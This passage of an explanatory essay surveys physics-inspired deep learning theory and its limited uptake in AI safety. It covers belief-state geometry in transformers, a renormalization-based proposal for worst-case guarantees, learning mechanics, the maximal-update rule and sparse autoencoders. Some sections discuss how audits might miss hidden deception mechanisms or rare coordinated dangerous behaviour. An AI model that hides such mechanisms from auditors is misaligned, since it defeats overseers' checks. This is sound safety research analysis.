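Engineers and statisticians have used this update rule, which they call filtering, to track hidden states since the 1960s, and "belief state" is a standard term in research on planning under uncertainty. In 2001 the machine learning researchers Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh introduced predictive state representations, which replace the belief about hidden states with a list of forecasts about observable events. In the example above, the two forecasts in the last columns of the table determine the belief exactly and could replace it.

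Shai and colleagues similarly describe a process by its distributions over possible futures, but none of their 33 references is about predictive state representations. They also don't cite Gaspard Lambrechts and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that recurrent networks trained to act on incomplete information carry information about belief states.

This is a citation gap but not a harmful reinvention, because both the prediction that a transformer trained only on next tokens would contain a specific shape and the experiment that confirmed it were new. The gap may still have been a practical disadvantage. In 2009 Daniel Hsu, Sham Kakade and Tong Zhang published a provably correct method for learning certain hidden Markov processes from their tokens alone, and belief-state researchers need something similar for natural language, where nobody knows the hidden process.

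### Questions from readers

Shai had announced the Mess3 result in April 2024 in a forum post, also called *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. One reader warned that the fractal was largely an artifact of the plotting method, but withdrew the objection after the researchers answered that a linear projection of the activations produces it directly. The objection was still partly right, because the fractal comes from the arithmetic of belief updating and any accurate observer of Mess3 would produce it. The fractal's intricacy makes an accidental match unlikely, but the network may only be tracking three probabilities.

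Another reader noticed that beliefs and next-token forecasts are equivalent in Mess3. About 600 days later, Shai reviewed the post and wrote that he should have included the experiment with the two random bits. He added that Simplex had a team looking for weaknesses in the theory, including on this point.

A more skeptical reader asked why anyone was surprised, since a good predictor must contain a model of whatever it predicts. But the paper describes a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand, which solved the random-bits task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear representation was therefore a discovery about what training produces. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) similarly proves that the input to a next-token predictor's output stage need not be a belief state.

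Readers also asked whether the network uses the beliefs to make its predictions, and whether anyone could find such a shape without already knowing the hidden process. The paper acknowledges that its experiments did not show how the network updates its beliefs.

### How attention approximates the update

Belief updating is sequential, because each new belief depends on the previous one. An attention head instead adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) asked what an observer would believe if each token could only make a separate correction to the starting belief. In Mess3, the correction from a token n places back shrinks as (1 − 3x)ⁿ, where x is the chance of moving to each of the other two states. For x = 0.15, a token keeps 55% of its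 influence one place back and 17% three places back.

They predicted that the activations just after the attention step would form a different fractal from the one reported in 2024, and that the rest of the layer would turn it into the full belief geometry. They found the intermediate fractal with principal component analysis, which identifies the directions in which the activations vary most. This is stronger evidence than a regression would provide, because the method isn't given the correct answer.

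They also predicted that a single attention head would fail when x is greater than 1/3. In that case 1 − 3x is negative, so a token's influence has to alternate in sign as it recedes into the past. A single head cannot reproduce this pattern because attention weights cannot be negative. Networks with one head did predict worse and had an incomplete belief geometry. With a second head, the network learned the predicted pattern, using one head for the positive contributions and the other for the negative ones.

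The intermediate fractal closely matched the calculation only when α, which sets how likely each state is to emit its own token, was between 0.2 and 0.6. Deviations grew gradually outside that range, which excludes the 0.85 used in the 2024 experiment. The calculation covers a single attention layer and one family of processes. Piotrowski and colleagues had no formula for the last step, in which the network converts the intermediate fractal into full beliefs.

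### From toy processes to language models

Shai called the research program a bet that might not be useful at scale. One obstacle is that a belief about everything that influences a text would need far more numbers than a residual stream contains. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), by Shai, Riechers and others, offers a possible solution. If the hidden process consists of independent parts, a network can keep a separate belief about each part in its own set of directions. Ten independent three-state parts have 59,049 joint states, but separate beliefs about them take only 20 numbers. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the idea to two interacting agents and proves that beliefs about the agents remain separable if they start out uncorrelated.

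Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six openly available language models. They gave each model 20,000 tokens from one of 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of them newly designed, and left it to work out the pattern from the prompt. At the best layer, linear regression explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in the correct beliefs. The model they examined most closely has 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, and each regression was trained on only 1,000 positions, so the regression could have fitted almost any labels at those positions. The evidence therefore comes from the 4,000 positions not used for training, where regressions on shuffled or random beliefs failed.

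These high scores overstate how closely the models follow the theory. In three of the four families of processes, sequences in which each token depended at most on the one before also gave surprisingly high scores, although the true sequences usually did better. The main model's predictions were typically about as good as those of an ideal observer who remembers only the last three to five tokens.

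The experiment partly answered whether models use their beliefs. When Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief in the last ten positions with a different one, the model's output moved toward the forecast that the new belief implies. Inserting random beliefs did not have this effect. But a belief includes a next-token forecast, and changing that part alone might have been enough to shift the output. Balcells and colleagues could not establish whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions.

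Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary language. A language model generated the text while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions, which were arranged in a ring. The choice of direction moved at random between neighbors. A small transformer trained on this text represented an ideal observer's beliefs about the current direction with an R² of 0.49. A second transformer, trained on text in which the nudges jumped between directions without regard to the ring, scored 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the fit does not depend on having learned the ring. The first transformer's average activations for the eight directions fitted the correct ring better than any of the 2,519 other possible orders, which is better evidence that it had learned the ring.

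In real text the hidden process is unknown. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that together form a triangle or a similar shape. (A sparse autoencoder splits a network's activations into many features, few of which are active at once.) Five of 13 candidate groups predicted the model's next tokens better than their best single feature did, and none of three random groups did. A second test pushed the model toward a corner of the shape and checked whether its text changed as expected. Four of the five groups could not be tested this way because the meaning of their corners was too unclear. The fifth scored 0.42, but one of the random groups scored 0.36. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

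### One step of renormalization

Searches like Levinson's also leave most of a network unexplained, and a safety auditor needs to know whether the unexplained part could matter. Physicists use renormalization to answer a similar question about materials. They describe a system at successively coarser scales and keep track of what each step discards.

A physicist might study a long row of atoms, each pointing up or down, in which neighbors agree 90% of the time. The physicist first ignores every second atom. The two atoms on either side of an ignored one agree if both match it or both differ from it, which has a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The remaining atoms can then be treated as neighbors in a row of the same kind, with a weaker link between them. Repeating the step lowers the agreement to 70%, 58% and then 51%, so on a large scale the atoms behave like independent coin tosses.

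By contrast, the effect of a weak magnetic field on each atom nearly doubles in the first step, because the remaining atoms also take on the field's pull on the removed ones. Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows over repeated steps and irrelevant if it shrinks. They can leave irrelevant quantities out of a large-scale description and often estimate the resulting error.

### The scale-aware interpretability proposal

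In February 2026, *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposed to do the same for neural networks. Its twelve authors include Vaintrob, the critic of singular learning theory, and Lucas Teixeira, a coauthor of the 2024 belief-state paper. They want a tool that reduces a network to a manageable set of coarse features and limits the effect of the details it discards. Ideally, no disturbance confined to those details could change a chosen behavior by more than a stated amount ε. With such a guarantee for deception, for example, an auditor would not have to check every weight for a hidden mechanism. The researchers argue that existing tools, including sparse autoencoders, cannot guarantee anything about what they miss.

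This guarantee is harder to obtain for a network than for a magnet. Suppose an auditor discards 1,000 details, each of which can change the behavior by 0.001. If the details vary independently, they typically change it by about 0.03 in total, but if they all change it in the same direction, the total is 1. Training could produce a network whose details are coordinated in this way, whereas there is no reason to expect such coordination among the small fluctuations in a magnet. Greenspan and colleagues would accept a probabilistic bound as a minimum, though they would prefer a strict one. A probabilistic bound might not cover the rare, coordinated case that an auditor worries about most.

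Much of the proposal is analogy, and Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that networks are renormalizable in the physicist's strict sense. Scale in a row of atoms is distance, but a network has several possible measures of scale, such as the length of text a feature depends on or how strongly activations vary in a given direction. They consider diffusion models the clearest parallel, because adding noise to an image removes fine detail before coarse shapes, but they say even this parallel is incomplete. They also observe that a larger sparse autoencoder may split one feature for "scientist" into features for Einstein and Turing. These new features need not match the scales the network itself uses, even though the split resembles an increase in resolution.

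A badly chosen renormalization step can make a description worse. On a two-dimensional grid, removing atoms one by one creates links between distant atoms, which complicates the description. Cutting those links makes it simple again but no longer exact. Very different materials can behave identically on a large scale, which physicists call universality, but Greenspan and colleagues see no fundamental reason to expect this of neural networks.

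They ask physicists, computer scientists, neuroscientists and AI safety researchers to develop the missing parts together: a scale that suits the network, a rule for discarding detail, a ranking of features by their influence on a chosen behavior, and a bound on the influence of the rest. They suggest testing candidate methods by disturbing the supposedly irrelevant directions and using artificial data whose hierarchy of features is known.

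The proposal's goal is a guarantee for a working language model, but the demonstrated results are about simpler systems. For the idealized case of infinitely wide networks, existing theory can rank features by how quickly the network learns them. Greenspan and colleagues expect the first rigorous guarantees to cover only toy models under restricted conditions.

### Predictions that could fail

The belief-state researchers took the bigger risk by predicting which shape they would find before they looked inside the network. Goldstein's hand-built transformer shows that they might not have found that shape. Piotrowski and colleagues made an even riskier prediction about the second attention head, and the deviations at high and low α show that measurements can contradict their calculation. How much credit physics deserves is debatable, since a statistician who knew the update rule could have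 predicted the same fractal.

Researchers lose this advantage with natural text because they cannot calculate the shape in advance. If Levinson had found no triangles in Gemma, the search method could have been at fault as easily as the theory. Balcells and colleagues kept the prediction testable by supplying their own hidden process, and so did Jerpelea.

Greenspan and colleagues have not yet made a comparable prediction. They expect many ways of discarding detail to fail, so any one failure would be little evidence against the general approach. But if someone specified a network, a behavior, the details to discard and a value of ε, a single disturbance of those details that changed the behavior by more than ε would disprove a strict guarantee.

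## 2025 to 2026: Whether the frictions slowed uptake in AI safety

By 2026, few AI safety researchers still expected a theory of deep learning. Lawrence Chan, who works on AI safety, wrote in *Quick Paper Review* that only three or four groups among the independent safety organizations still hoped for one. He saw similar pessimism among the engineers who build AI systems and among academics, including some who used to work on theory. The disputes over proof and priority may have contributed to this pessimism. A simpler possibility is that physics-style work had given safety researchers little they could use.

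### The case for learning mechanics

Chan was reviewing the April 2026 paper in which Simon and colleagues proposed learning mechanics. They concede that engineers still train networks largely by trial and error and make little use of theory in daily practice, but they present five lines of evidence that a theory is emerging.

Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. For example, a network with only linear layers learns the strongest patterns in its data first if its weights start small, and a pattern twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn. Researchers can also simplify a network by letting its width or depth go to infinity.

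Some measured quantities follow simple laws, such as neural scaling laws. Another law concerns sharpness, the steepest curvature of the training loss. Along a direction with curvature h, the loss rises by about ½hw² at a distance w from a minimum, and a gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. When researchers train networks on all the data at every step, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η, or 200 for a learning rate of 0.01, and stays there.

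The fourth line of evidence is that theorists have worked out how some training settings depend on one another. If an engineer doubles the learning rate and the number of examples per step, and halves the number of steps, stochastic gradient descent follows nearly the same path. The fifth is that different networks often learn similar things. Diffusion models with different designs can produce nearly identical images from the same random noise.

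This is still far from a theory of language models. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reliably predict a scaling law's exponent from the data and the network's design. They also point out that much of the work depends on what they call the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that practical networks approximate infinite ones. Nobody has stated this belief precisely or proved it.

They prefer accurate average-case predictions to rigorous worst-case bounds, which limits what the theory could do for safety. A model that behaves dangerously in one conversation out of a million performs almost the same on average as a safe model, but a billion conversations would include about a thousand dangerous ones. An average-case theory could help only if it also predicted how often such rare events happen. Greenspan and colleagues want worst-case guarantees, though they have not yet produced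 one for a realistic network.

Simon and colleagues warn newcomers that machine learning conferences tend to reward technical complexity and undervalue simplicity. They give no data for this, and the two physics-style papers that NeurIPS honored in 2025 are weak evidence against it. They also advise against adding an engineering benefit to a scientific paper just to make it look relevant. That may be good advice for scientists, but it will not persuade readers who judge a theory by its uses.

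Simon and colleagues propose an exchange with researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in a network's activations and that a mechanism occupies only a small part of the network. Learning mechanics could establish when training produces networks that fit these assumptions and explain how their mechanisms form. In return, interpretability researchers would supply phenomena for the theory to explain. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology.

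### What the safety side objected to

In his review, Chan mainly objects that the applications are weak. He wrote that researchers had mostly used learning mechanics to produce more learning mechanics, explaining results that experiments had already found. He made an exception for rules about adjusting training settings as networks grow, but the engineers he had talked to did not find academic theories of this kind useful for large language models. He also thought the program lacked ambition because it offers no hope of identifying the algorithm that a particular network has learned, which is what a safety auditor would want to know.

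Chan does not complain about missing proofs. When a commenter called the state of the theory impressive, Chan answered that theorists also had sophisticated mathematics in 2016, and that it had proved even less relevant. The commenter thought it was informative that the theory explained little about language models, because this suggested that the explanation lies in the data. Chan asked why a theory of data would be any more useful.

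### Setting the learning rate for a wider network

Both sides accept one success, the maximal-update rule, which Greg Yang and colleagues developed at Microsoft. It lets engineers find good training settings on a small network and reuse them on a much wider one.

Suppose a hidden unit adds up signals from n units in the layer below. The starting weights are random, with a typical size of 1/√n, so the contributions partly cancel and their sum is about 1 at any width. During training, the Adam algorithm moves each weight by about the learning rate η, mostly in directions that reinforce one another, so one step changes the sum by roughly ηn. With η = 0.001, the change is about 0.1 at a width of 100 and 10 at a width of 10,000, which would destabilize the wider network. The rule therefore divides the learning rate for hidden layers by n.

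The output layer's weights need a different starting size. If they are typically of size 1/√n, the output can change by 1 when every hidden unit changes by only 1/√n, because n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1. At a width of 10,000, each unit has to change by only 0.01, and in the infinite limit the network stops learning new features. If the output weights are of size 1/n instead, every unit has to change by about 1, so the network keeps learning features at any width.

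| Weights | Typical starting size | Learning rate for Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer | Does not depend on n | Does not depend on n |
| Hidden layers | 1/√n | Proportional to 1/n |
| Output layer | 1/n | Proportional to 1/n |

Under the new rule, an engineer who finds that a hidden-layer learning rate of 0.004 works best at a width of 256 would use 0.000125 at a width of 8,192. In 2022 Yang's group, which included researchers at OpenAI, trained transformers of several widths. With the usual settings, the best learning rate fell as the networks widened, but with the new rule, the best rate before scaling hardly changed. The group also tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used its settings to train a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. That version outperformed the published model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the full training run. The chip company Cerebras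 used the rule for some of the language models it released in 2023, so at least some engineers found it useful.

Yang's theorems about the limit of infinite width do not fully explain why the rule works. Simon and colleagues note that the width of real networks is far smaller than the size of their datasets, and that the rule is useful only if the best settings stabilize quickly as width grows. Later researchers have found evidence that a few properties of the weight matrices do stabilize quickly. Engineers could use the rule without this explanation because they could test it by training a few small networks. They can also derive much the same rule without Yang's theorems, using a short calculation with linear layers.

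The rule does little for safety because it controls only how much a network changes during training. It gives the same learning rate whether the network is learning to answer honestly or to deceive. It also makes large models cheaper to tune, which may help developers more than the people who check the models for safety.

### Chan's partial retraction

Three days after his review, Chan published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had thought of the maximal-update rule as the work of one brilliant person, but when he reread the literature, he found that Yang had built on several years of work at Google Brain, where researchers calculated how signals grow or fade as they pass through a random network. Chan now credited this tradition with making cumulative progress and predictions that experiments had confirmed.

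Chan had overlooked the Google work partly because of its name. The Google researchers called it mean-field theory, but so did a separate group studying how two-layer networks change during training. Chan knew the second literature and assumed that he had covered the subject. Earlier citation gaps had often arisen for the opposite reason, because two fields used different names for the same thing. A commenter also pointed out that Chan had credited Lee and colleagues, but not Matthews and colleagues, with showing that deep random networks approach Gaussian processes. Chan added the missing paper in a footnote.

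Chan's retraction was limited. He still did not think anyone was close to explaining why large networks do well on new data or which features they learn. A commenter who had read about the maximal-update rule doubted that it could lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety, and Chan agreed that its main use was elsewhere. He used to suggest singular learning theory or work on superposition to mathematically inclined newcomers, but would now probably suggest starting with mean-field theory and Yang's papers.

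### A toy model that became a tool

Chan's best example of useful theory was the study of superposition, the overlapping storage of features. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained very small networks to compress a list of features and then recover it. In the smallest case, a network must store two features, x₁ and x₂, in a single number. It can store h = x₁ − x₂, then read a positive h as x₁ and a negative h as x₂. This works unless both features are active at once. If each is independently active 5% of the time, the network makes a mistake on 0.25% of inputs, compared with 5% for a network that stores only x₁.

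Elhage's group found that larger versions of the network arranged their features in regular shapes, such as a pentagon for five features in two dimensions. As the group varied how rare a feature was, the network switched abruptly between ignoring it and storing it, which the group called a phase change. Several of the researchers had doctorates in physics. The group relied mainly on experiments and did not prove that large networks behave the same way.

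Their results suggested that a researcher could separate the overlapping features again. A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations a and looks for a longer list of features f, none of them negative, and a matrix D that together minimize

|a − Df|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second pushes most features to zero. In 2023 Anthropic used this method to split 512 neurons of a small language model into more than 4,000 features. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, working outside the large AI companies, did something similar with openly available models. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from one of its commercial models.

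Greenspan and colleagues hope to repeat this path from hypothesis to toy model to practical tool. Chan wrote in the comments on *Quick Paper Review* that toy models of superposition had arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because at least one leading AI company uses variants of sparse autoencoders in production. He added that the more mathematical work on how networks compute with overlapping features had not contributed to this success.

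Sparse autoencoders spread although nobody had proved that they recover the features a network uses. Part of the idea was also old, since Bruno Olshausen and David Field had used sparse codes to model the visual cortex in 1996. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simpler classifiers were better at detecting harmful requests, and it gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

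This comparison does not isolate the effect of usefulness, because Anthropic could test the method on its own models and safety researchers already followed the company's work closely. A small outside group developing the learning coefficient had neither advantage. However, Cunningham's results show that researchers could develop the method without access to a commercial model.

### Weighing the explanations

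Unproved steps do little to explain why uptake of physics-style work in AI safety has been limited. Sparse autoencoders spread without proofs, and singular learning theory did not become a standard tool despite Watanabe's theorems. Many safety researchers also publish on forums that don't require proofs. Rigor could become more important if anyone offers the kind of guarantee that Greenspan's group wants, because a gap in the derivation could hide the failure an auditor is looking for.

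Reinvention did little to slow uptake either. In late 2025, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reported complaints from natural language processing researchers that safety researchers new to mechanistic interpretability do not engage with mainstream conferences and so rediscover existing methods. Duplicated work wastes time, but students and funders kept coming to interpretability anyway.

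Where researchers publish probably has some effect on uptake. In 2023, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, described why safety researchers outside universities avoided machine learning conferences. Some said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and others did not know how to write such papers or were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers very long in AI. Safety researchers with these habits could easily miss work published in a physics journal. But Timaeus and Simplex post on the same forums as other safety groups, so venue cannot explain why people who read their work made little use of it.

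Krueger said many researchers feel they have to join a company to study the best models, although some company employees have little more access than academics. Limited access to these models matters less for the physics-style programs than it may seem. Balcells and colleagues tested belief states in six openly available language models. They were limited by not knowing the hidden process that generates ordinary text, which no AI company knows either.

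Researchers, employers and funders in AI safety often know one another socially, and even people who work on alignment must earn the trust of existing members before they can join the AI Alignment Forum. This insularity makes it harder for a university physicist to be noticed, but it should be a much smaller problem for Timaeus, Simplex and Principles of Intelligence, which belong to the same community. If insularity were the main obstacle, safety researchers should have adopted those groups' methods much faster than they adopted academic theory. Chan's review gives little sign of that, but nobody has measured it.

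The lack of useful tools fits the evidence best. It explains why scaling rules and sparse autoencoders spread while more elaborate theories did not, and Chan gave the same reason. The explanation is partly circular, though, because people learn whether a method is useful by trying it. If insularity keeps them from hearing about a method, they may never learn that it works.

### Direct evidence of uptake

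In July 2025, Apart Research, Timaeus and PIBBSS (now Principles of Intelligence) ran a weekend AI safety hackathon open to physicists, online and in several cities. Speakers included Jesse Hoogland, Paul Riechers and Dmitry Vaintrob. Mentors included Daniel Kunin and Eric Michaud, who later helped write the learning mechanics paper. The organizers asked participants to start from a safety problem instead of a favorite physics method, and warned them not to mistake an analogy for a law. The event shows that the academic and safety groups were in contact, but it was a small investment, with $2,000 in prizes. No count exists of how many participants went on to work in AI safety.

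Funding figures are not much more helpful. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to powerful AI, according to Transformer, which gets most of its money from the same funder. No published breakdown shows how much of this went to physics-style research. Academic researchers also have other sources of support, such as the AI company Imbue, which paid for the retreat where the learning mechanics paper began.

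In that paper, Simon and colleagues cite work by Shai's, Hoogland's and Greenspan's groups, and thank Hoogland and Greenspan for their comments. They also write that researchers in singular learning theory seek the same goal with different tools. At least some academic theorists therefore know the safety literature well. Nobody has counted citations between the two fields as a whole, and a paper that invites collaboration probably cites more safety research than a typical theory paper.

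AI companies have adopted physicists' empirical methods more readily than their derivations. In 2020, the theoretical physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues described scaling laws for language models, and companies use such laws to decide how to divide computing power between larger models and more data. Chan mentions no company that uses the learning coefficient, belief states or renormalization. No survey covers what companies have tried internally.

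### Cheaper proofs and calculations

Proofs became much easier to produce in 2026, when AI systems wrote machine-checked proofs of conjectures that had been open for decades. They have also worked on learning theory and replica predictions, usually with people checking the results.

In 2019 Tom Viering, Alexander Mey and Marco Loog asked whether the learning curves of some standard methods always improve on average with more data. The answer is not obvious, because double descent can make more data harmful. One simple open case was estimating the variance of a bell curve whose mean is known. The average prediction penalty, measured on a logarithmic scale, is about 0.82 with three examples, 0.36 with four and 0.07 with ten, but nobody had proved that it never rises. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2025) reports that an unreleased version of GPT-5.2 Pro proved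 this for bell curves in any number of dimensions. The public version then found a proof on its first attempt without seeing the earlier proof. It also reversed an inequality in another argument, which made a bound look better than it was.

Nakajima used GPT-5 to help prove that the replica-symmetric equations for the ±1 perceptron have only one solution. According to *Uniqueness of Replica-symmetric Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* (2025), the model received a problem and a proposed strategy and filled in the intermediate steps. People checked the details and found gaps and errors in its answers. No computer verified the final proof, whereas Shmalo's proof of the 0.833 capacity depends on computer-verified inequalities.

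Researchers can now divide heuristic and rigorous work between people and machines. In *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026), people did the replica calculation without AI, and Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the proof of the main theorem. In *Reentrance and temperature chaos in the $p$-spin Ising spin glass* (2026), a study of magnets, a physicist chose the strategy and had Anthropic's models carry out the derivations, then checked every step and used OpenAI's models to look for errors.

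Some derivations still use heuristic steps. In October 2026, Franchini and colleagues rederived the perceptron formulas by assuming that the score for each pattern is a positive mixture of exponential functions. The ordinary rule, which scores a pattern as either right or wrong, is not such a mixture. They put that rule into the finished formula and recovered Krauth and Mézard's expression, but their derivation does not prove that this step is valid.

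AI assistance also leaves experts with a good deal of work. *Statistical Proof as a Window into Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tested AI models on eight research-level problems in statistics. It concludes that statisticians need to state a problem precisely, redirect a model that chooses a poor strategy, and recognize an argument that looks convincing but is wrong.

Physicists' calculations are getting cheaper as well. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished problems that each take a leading physicist about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of less than $3 per correct answer. Its initial score was nearly 90%, but it rose when several of the physicists' own solutions turned out to contain subtle errors. Andreas Karch, who had supplied one of the wrong answers, now has the model check one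 of his old papers each day, and it finds something to comment on in almost every one.

These tools could reduce several of the old frictions. A physicist can ask them for a proof of a heuristic result, and a reviewer can get help with a thirty-page derivation. Juan Maldacena, a leading theoretical physicist, told Kagan-Kans that he also uses AI to search the literature, which could help authors find earlier work that used another name for the same idea. But a safety researcher still can't tell from a proof about a perceptron with random inputs whether the result applies to a language model.

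Simon and colleagues considered the objection that AI will understand itself before people understand it. They replied that experts will stay involved for some time, and that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can follow. Chan thought this was their weakest reply, largely because he doubted that present theory was useful. If safety researchers still make little use of physics-style work once proofs are easy to produce, that would be strong evidence that a lack of proofs was never the main obstacle.
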